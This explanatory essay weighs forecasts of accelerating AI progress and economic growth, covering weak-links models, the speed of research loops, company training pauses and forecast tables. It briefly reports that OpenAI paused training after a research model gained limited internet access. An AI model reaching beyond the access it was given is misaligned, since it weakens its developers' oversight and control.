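| σ | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

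Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, while Davidson and colleagues use 1 in their main model. Much of the disagreement comes from this number, which is very hard to measure for changes this large. *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticises an estimate of how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold. Output would rise 300-fold with a σ of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with a σ of 0.5. The comment objects that past data cover much smaller changes. Remote workers might easily replace other workers at first, then become almost useless once the only work left must be done in person.

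Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. It accelerates in both of their main cases because automation produces ideas that allow more automation. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

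If people always had to do 5 per cent of the work, infinitely productive machines for the other 95 per cent would multiply output by only 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at their tasks.

Different initial growth rates explain part of the gap between these decades and Davidson and colleagues' six years. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate the time to infinity as one divided by the product of the initial growth rate and the amount by which the combined strength exceeds one. In their computer case, a strength of 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2 per cent give 23 years. Weak links stretch this to about 40 years in the full simulation. By the same formula, a sector with the same strength that started at 50 per cent growth, as AI easily could, would need less than two years.

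The historical record supports Jones's view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published his article, repeats his observation that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In that time, electricity, engines and computers transformed the economy and many inventions automated parts of research, but the long-run growth rate hardly changed.

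The measurements behind the simulations are less reliable. To measure the speed of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began to do them. They calculate from the answers that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

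### Replies to the weak-links argument

Companies try hardest to improve whatever holds them back. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out, because in the model a new idea improves machines for every task at once. Coey also notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular. Another problem is that capable AI existed in only the last few of the more than 40 years the data cover.

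Physical work would be less of a bottleneck if robots could do it. 80,000 Hours cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Robots can build more robots, so the workforce grows along with output. But 80,000 Hours concedes that the process would stall without robots, because once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred experts checking every small decision, another AI chip earns less than it costs.

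Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones supposes. Both figures are far above any growth rate the United States has sustained, so the dispute is about how much growth would accelerate.

Jones has the better case about GDP over the next decade. Most of the economy involves physical work, personal contact or legal responsibility, and companies cannot remove all of these limits at once. The argument is less convincing for AI research, which involves far fewer kinds of tasks. Research also has bottlenecks, but a company could remove most of them without automating hospitals or building sites.

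### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could therefore accelerate while the economy does not, because the research loop needs only narrow abilities, not the broad ones that raise output. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad abilities can also accelerate, but only if the effect of better algorithms on them does not fade too fast.

Suppose the research loop and the direct effect of past progress add up to 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.2 per cent, perhaps because good training data for practical work are scarce. The sum for broad abilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and their growth slows.

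That would also weaken the link between research and investment. Suppose these are the two loops in the two-loop example. Investment still speeds up research with a cross-effect of 0.6, but research's effect on investment is only 0.1 because narrow abilities earn so little. The combined strength falls from 1.1 to 0.74.

Programming weakens this objection, because AI researchers need it and customers pay for it. Revenue from coding agents can fund the research loop for some time even if AI makes little progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be fastest on tasks that a program can check, such as software and mathematics, and slower in messier fields.

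Narrow abilities can still be dangerous. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, since breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI system that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before AI can run a bank.

### How long one turn takes

How soon progress can accelerate depends on the time each loop takes to complete one turn. Releases of new AI models can follow one another quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted four from Google DeepMind in seven weeks in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Other steps are much slower:

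| Loop | Step that sets the pace | Interval | Turns in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, by improving existing models | New release | Weeks | Several |
| Research, by training new models | Experiments and training | 3 months to a year | 1 to 4 |
| Research on chips | New generation of chips | About a year, Nvidia's aim since 2024 | At most 1 |
| Adoption by programmers | Switch to a better model | 9 weeks for the leader to lose half its share of use | Several |
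| Adoption by other firms | Reorganisation | Years; more than 40 for electricity in factories | Less than 1 |
| Investment | Building a data centre | 1 to 3 years | Less than 1 |
| Reliance | Training new experts | 5 to 10 years | Less than 1 |

Only the research loop, working through software, can drive acceleration within a year. Programmers switch models just as quickly, but their use speeds up AI progress mainly by bringing in revenue, and the new data centres this revenue helps fund take too long to build. A company can move faster by shifting chips it already has from customers to research. The reliance loop is far too slow to matter within a year.

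If the research loop is above the threshold of one by itself, acceleration can proceed at the pace of software. If it needs the investment loop to get there, each round has to wait for new data centres, which take at least a year just to build. For example, a research loop of 0.56 and an investment loop of 0.5 add up to more than one, but acceleration would show up over several years rather than within a single year.

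Slow loops can contribute to a year of fast progress because their results arrive continuously. Chips that AI companies ordered in 2024 and 2025 came into use in 2026, just as AI was becoming much more useful to researchers. This overlap can speed up progress sharply even if neither loop has become stronger.

80,000 Hours describes two groups of forecasters who differ mainly about which loop matters most. One group, which includes many computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers, expects the software loop to bring an explosion over 3 to 12 months. The other, which includes many economists, expects chips and robots to bring a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The intervals in the table are compatible with both views, since the software loop could run out of easy improvements within a year while the slower loops continue.

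### What happens when training stops

Pausing one part of AI development could test how much progress depends on it. If a company halted all its work for six weeks, including research, hiring and construction, it would resume where it had left off, and every later advance would come six weeks late, whether its progress was steady or accelerating. If it halted only some of the work, the delay should be shorter.

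Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a partial pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). To improve security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller research projects continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

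That is only 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The research loop could still be strong, because researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, then use the results when training starts. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, so it mostly reflects the modellers' belief that little depends on the date of one training run.

Amodei also announced two measures that affect other parts of the loops. Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. This postpones revenue, but its own researchers can still use the models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If new models came every three months and all progress depended on them, this wait would slow progress by about 13 per cent.

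The 14-day wait could provide unusually good evidence, because Anthropic could compare its researchers' output just before and just after they get the new model, while staff and chips stay almost the same. The comparison would come close to measuring how much one more point on the capability index adds to research, which is the least certain number in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to learn from because they were so short that they are easy to miss in the scores of models released months apart. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful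 attempts (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*).

### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) is about AI abilities, as is the estimate reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind. Others predict economic growth:

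| Source and date | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | 20% and 8% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | Judgement, in a METR pilot study |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | Personal judgement |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Estimated speed-up of research at one company |
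| Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Personal judgement |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | Economic growth of 2.5% by 2075, or almost 10% by 2040 | Past automation in all business, or in computers |
| Bayesian Investor, July 2026 | Economic growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Earlier automation than Jones expects |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The first forecast in the table already looks too cautious, since METR judged in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasts have generally moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's update was large. Before it, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

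That change depends heavily on a speed-up at one company. The authors also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. If the true figure is near the low end, or if other companies cannot repeat it, there is much less reason to expect AI to replace the best researchers in 2027.

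The economic forecasts draw on longer records, but those records contain almost nothing comparable to an AI researcher. 80,000 Hours notes that, judging by financial markets, investors do not seem to expect faster growth either, though they have no more experience of such a technology than economists do. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of them. Their slower case and the AI Futures Project's forecast could both come true, but only if AI replaced the best AI researchers in 2027 and the economy's other bottlenecks then held growth down for nearly fifty years.
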